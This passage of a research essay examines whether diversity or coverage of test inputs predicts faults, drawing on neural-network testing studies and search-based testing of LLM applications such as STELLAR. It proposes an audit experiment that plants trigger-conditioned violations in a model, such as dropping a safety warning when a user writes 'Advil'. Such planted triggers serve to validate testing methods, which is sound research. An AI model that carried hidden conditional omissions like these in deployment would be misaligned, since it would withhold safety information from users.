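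F is a matrix with one row for each image, and det is the determinant. The result is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, which is large when the rows point in very different directions. For two rows of length 1, it is 0.19 if their cosine similarity is 0.9, and 0.91 if the similarity is 0.3.

Many images are misclassified for the same reason, so the researchers counted kinds of fault instead of individual errors. They sorted the misclassified images into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check the clusters, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one cluster at a time. One network then correctly classified 69% of that cluster's remaining images and 30% of those in other clusters, so the clusters had some connection to the causes of the errors.

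They then drew 60 random sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared diversity with the number of faults. For four of the six pairings of network and dataset, the rank correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. At a correlation of 0.3, the more diverse of two sets would contain more kinds of fault about 60% of the time. Most neuron-based criteria had no significant correlation with faults. The results therefore favour diversity over neuron coverage, but diversity was only a weak predictor of faults.

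Some of the correlation could be circular. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the same image features to measure a set's diversity and to cluster the errors, so a more diverse set might contain more error clusters simply because it contains more clusters of any kind. To test this, they clustered all the images, including the correctly classified ones. Sets that covered more of these clusters didn't contain more faults, which is some evidence against the circular explanation. They ran this check for only two networks.

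Diversity also had no significant correlation with the share of images that a network misclassified. If phrasings showed the same pattern, an auditor could expect a more varied suite to expose slightly more kinds of violation, but couldn't use the suite's diversity to judge whether the violation rate was accurate.

There is little independent support. *DeepGD* (2023) presents a method for selecting diverse tests, but it comes from the same research group and relies on the earlier correlation. *TopoMap* (2025) cites that correlation to support choosing inputs by combinations of features, an approach closer to linguistic cells.

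*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is less favourable to diversity measures. It compared ranking altered images by diversity with ranking them by how close each came to causing an error. One measure of closeness was the network's highest score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one. Ranking by closeness found more errors in every scenario, and diversity was especially weak when the alterations were small.

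The two studies don't contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues counted misclassified images, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted kinds of fault. If a model omits the warning from 100 nearly identical fragments, that is 100 violations but perhaps one kind of fault.

### Evidence from language models

Tests on language models are more recent and give mixed results. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) examines choosing test inputs for a fixed prompt that differ from earlier inputs. On average, diverse selection tended to reveal more failures, especially when difference was measured by how well two texts compress together. Two other measures, based on two-word sequences and sentence embeddings, gave no statistically significant improvement over random selection. Results varied a lot between tasks. The inputs were also different problems rather than different wordings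 of one problem.

Sorokin and colleagues' *STELLAR* comes closer to an audit of phrasings. Their program picks a combination of features, has a language model write a message with those features, sends it to the system under test and scores the reply. It then recombines the features of the messages that were most successful at exposing failures. It exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, which included random testing and ASTRAL, a method that works through a table of feature combinations. In these tests, following up on failures worked better than covering the table.

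But guided search tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a later version, described in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. The program keeps an archive of failing messages and rewards new ones for being far from it in embedding space. It also regularly replaces some messages that didn't cause failures. In one variant, it draws several candidate replacements at random and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

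The researchers ran more than a million tests on five systems. Guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly every configuration. Adding the reward for diversity led to fewer failures but a wider range of failure types on all five systems. This resembles the result for images, where diversity was linked to the number of faults but not to the number of errors.

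However, the features include content, such as which restaurant the user wants, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording. Also, a language model wrote the messages and, in most cases, another judged the replies.

No published study appears to have tested a coverage score for different phrasings of the same request. Nobody has shown that suites with higher coverage find more violations than other suites of the same size, or that they estimate the violation rate more accurately.

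### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could answer both questions by giving models violations whose causes they know. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* provides a precedent, since its experiments use 101 deliberately damaged copies of an image classifier as stand-ins for real faults. For phrasings, the simplest method is to take a model that reliably gives the ibuprofen warning and add a program that deletes the warning under set conditions. The conditions should relate to the auditor's cells in different ways:

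| Planted violation | Relation to the cells |
|---|---|
| The model omits the warning from 20% of its replies to dialect messages | Matches one feature |
| It always omits the warning from anxious dialect messages with many typos | Matches a combination of three features |
| It omits the warning whenever the user writes "Advil" | Cuts across the cells |
| It omits the warning from 2% of replies, chosen at random | None |

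The people who choose these violations shouldn't be the ones who define the cells, or they might plant violations that the score is bound to detect. Some of the models should also have violations that arose naturally in training, because researchers don't know which row of the table real models resemble.

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Collect several thousand real messages that make the request, with labels from people who can recognise the dialects. Set them aside, and use them only to measure each model's true violation rate and the share of traffic in each cell.
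2. Generate a pool of about 10,000 other phrasings and record several replies to each from every model.
3. Draw 500 suites of 400 phrasings from the pool, with coverage ranging from low to complete. Chen and colleagues used 500 equal-sized sets for each setting in their study of neural networks.
4. For each suite, count the different planted violations it exposes and calculate the error in its estimated violation rate, both with and without weighting.
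5. Compare the results with those of random suites, proportional suites and suites chosen for a high diversity score, all of the same size.

The same phrasing can appear in many suites, so recording the replies once avoids generating them again for each suite. Using many suites improves precision, because sampling error in a single suite of 400 could easily hide the effect of a missing cell.

The researchers should measure the number of violations found separately from the error in the estimated rate, because coverage could improve one and worsen the other, as in the two-cell example.

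To test whether the score responds to anything besides novelty, the researchers could also add two equally large batches of new phrasings to a suite, one that causes violations and one that doesn't, as Ren and colleagues did with altered texts. Coverage should rise by the same amount for both if they reach the same number of new cells. If it rises more for the violations in models with natural faults, real failures tend to lie in neglected cells.

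If coverage predicts violations only in the first two rows of the table, the result only confirms that cells catch the faults they match. Coverage would deserve some trust if it also predicted natural violations. Otherwise, auditors could still use cells to check which users a suite includes, but a high score would be no reason to expect fewer undiscovered faults.

### A record, a predictor and a target

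Coverage can also serve as a record of what the suite omits. The auditor lists the kinds of message that are missing and how common each kind is among users. This list is useful even if violations are spread evenly across the cells, since readers can see which groups the results don't describe. But the labels must be correct. If a language model writes a caricature of Indian English and a classifier accepts it, the auditor will wrongly record that cell as covered.

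The percentage of cells covered is less informative than the list of missing cells, because missing a cell with 10% of the traffic lowers the percentage by the same amount as missing one with 0.1%. Measuring the share of held-out real messages whose kind occurs in the suite avoids this problem, because common kinds count for more.

Using coverage to predict faults requires evidence that real violations cluster in cells, and so far there is no such evidence for phrasings. The theory does give auditors a reason to add tests where they suspect trouble, but it doesn't give them a reason to trust a general score that counts suspicious and ordinary cells alike.

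The greatest risk comes from using the score as a target. It is easy to raise the score by generating one message for each empty cell, and even easier to do so by merging difficult cells. A language model asked for a polite fragment in a rare dialect with many typos will produce one even if nobody writes that way. Researchers could test for this in the same experiment by instructing a generator to maximise coverage, then checking whether the resulting suites still find more violations than random ones.

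A reward for variety can still help a search program by steering it away from failures it has already found, as it did in the follow-up to *STELLAR*. But the auditor needs a separate, unguided sample to estimate the violation rate.
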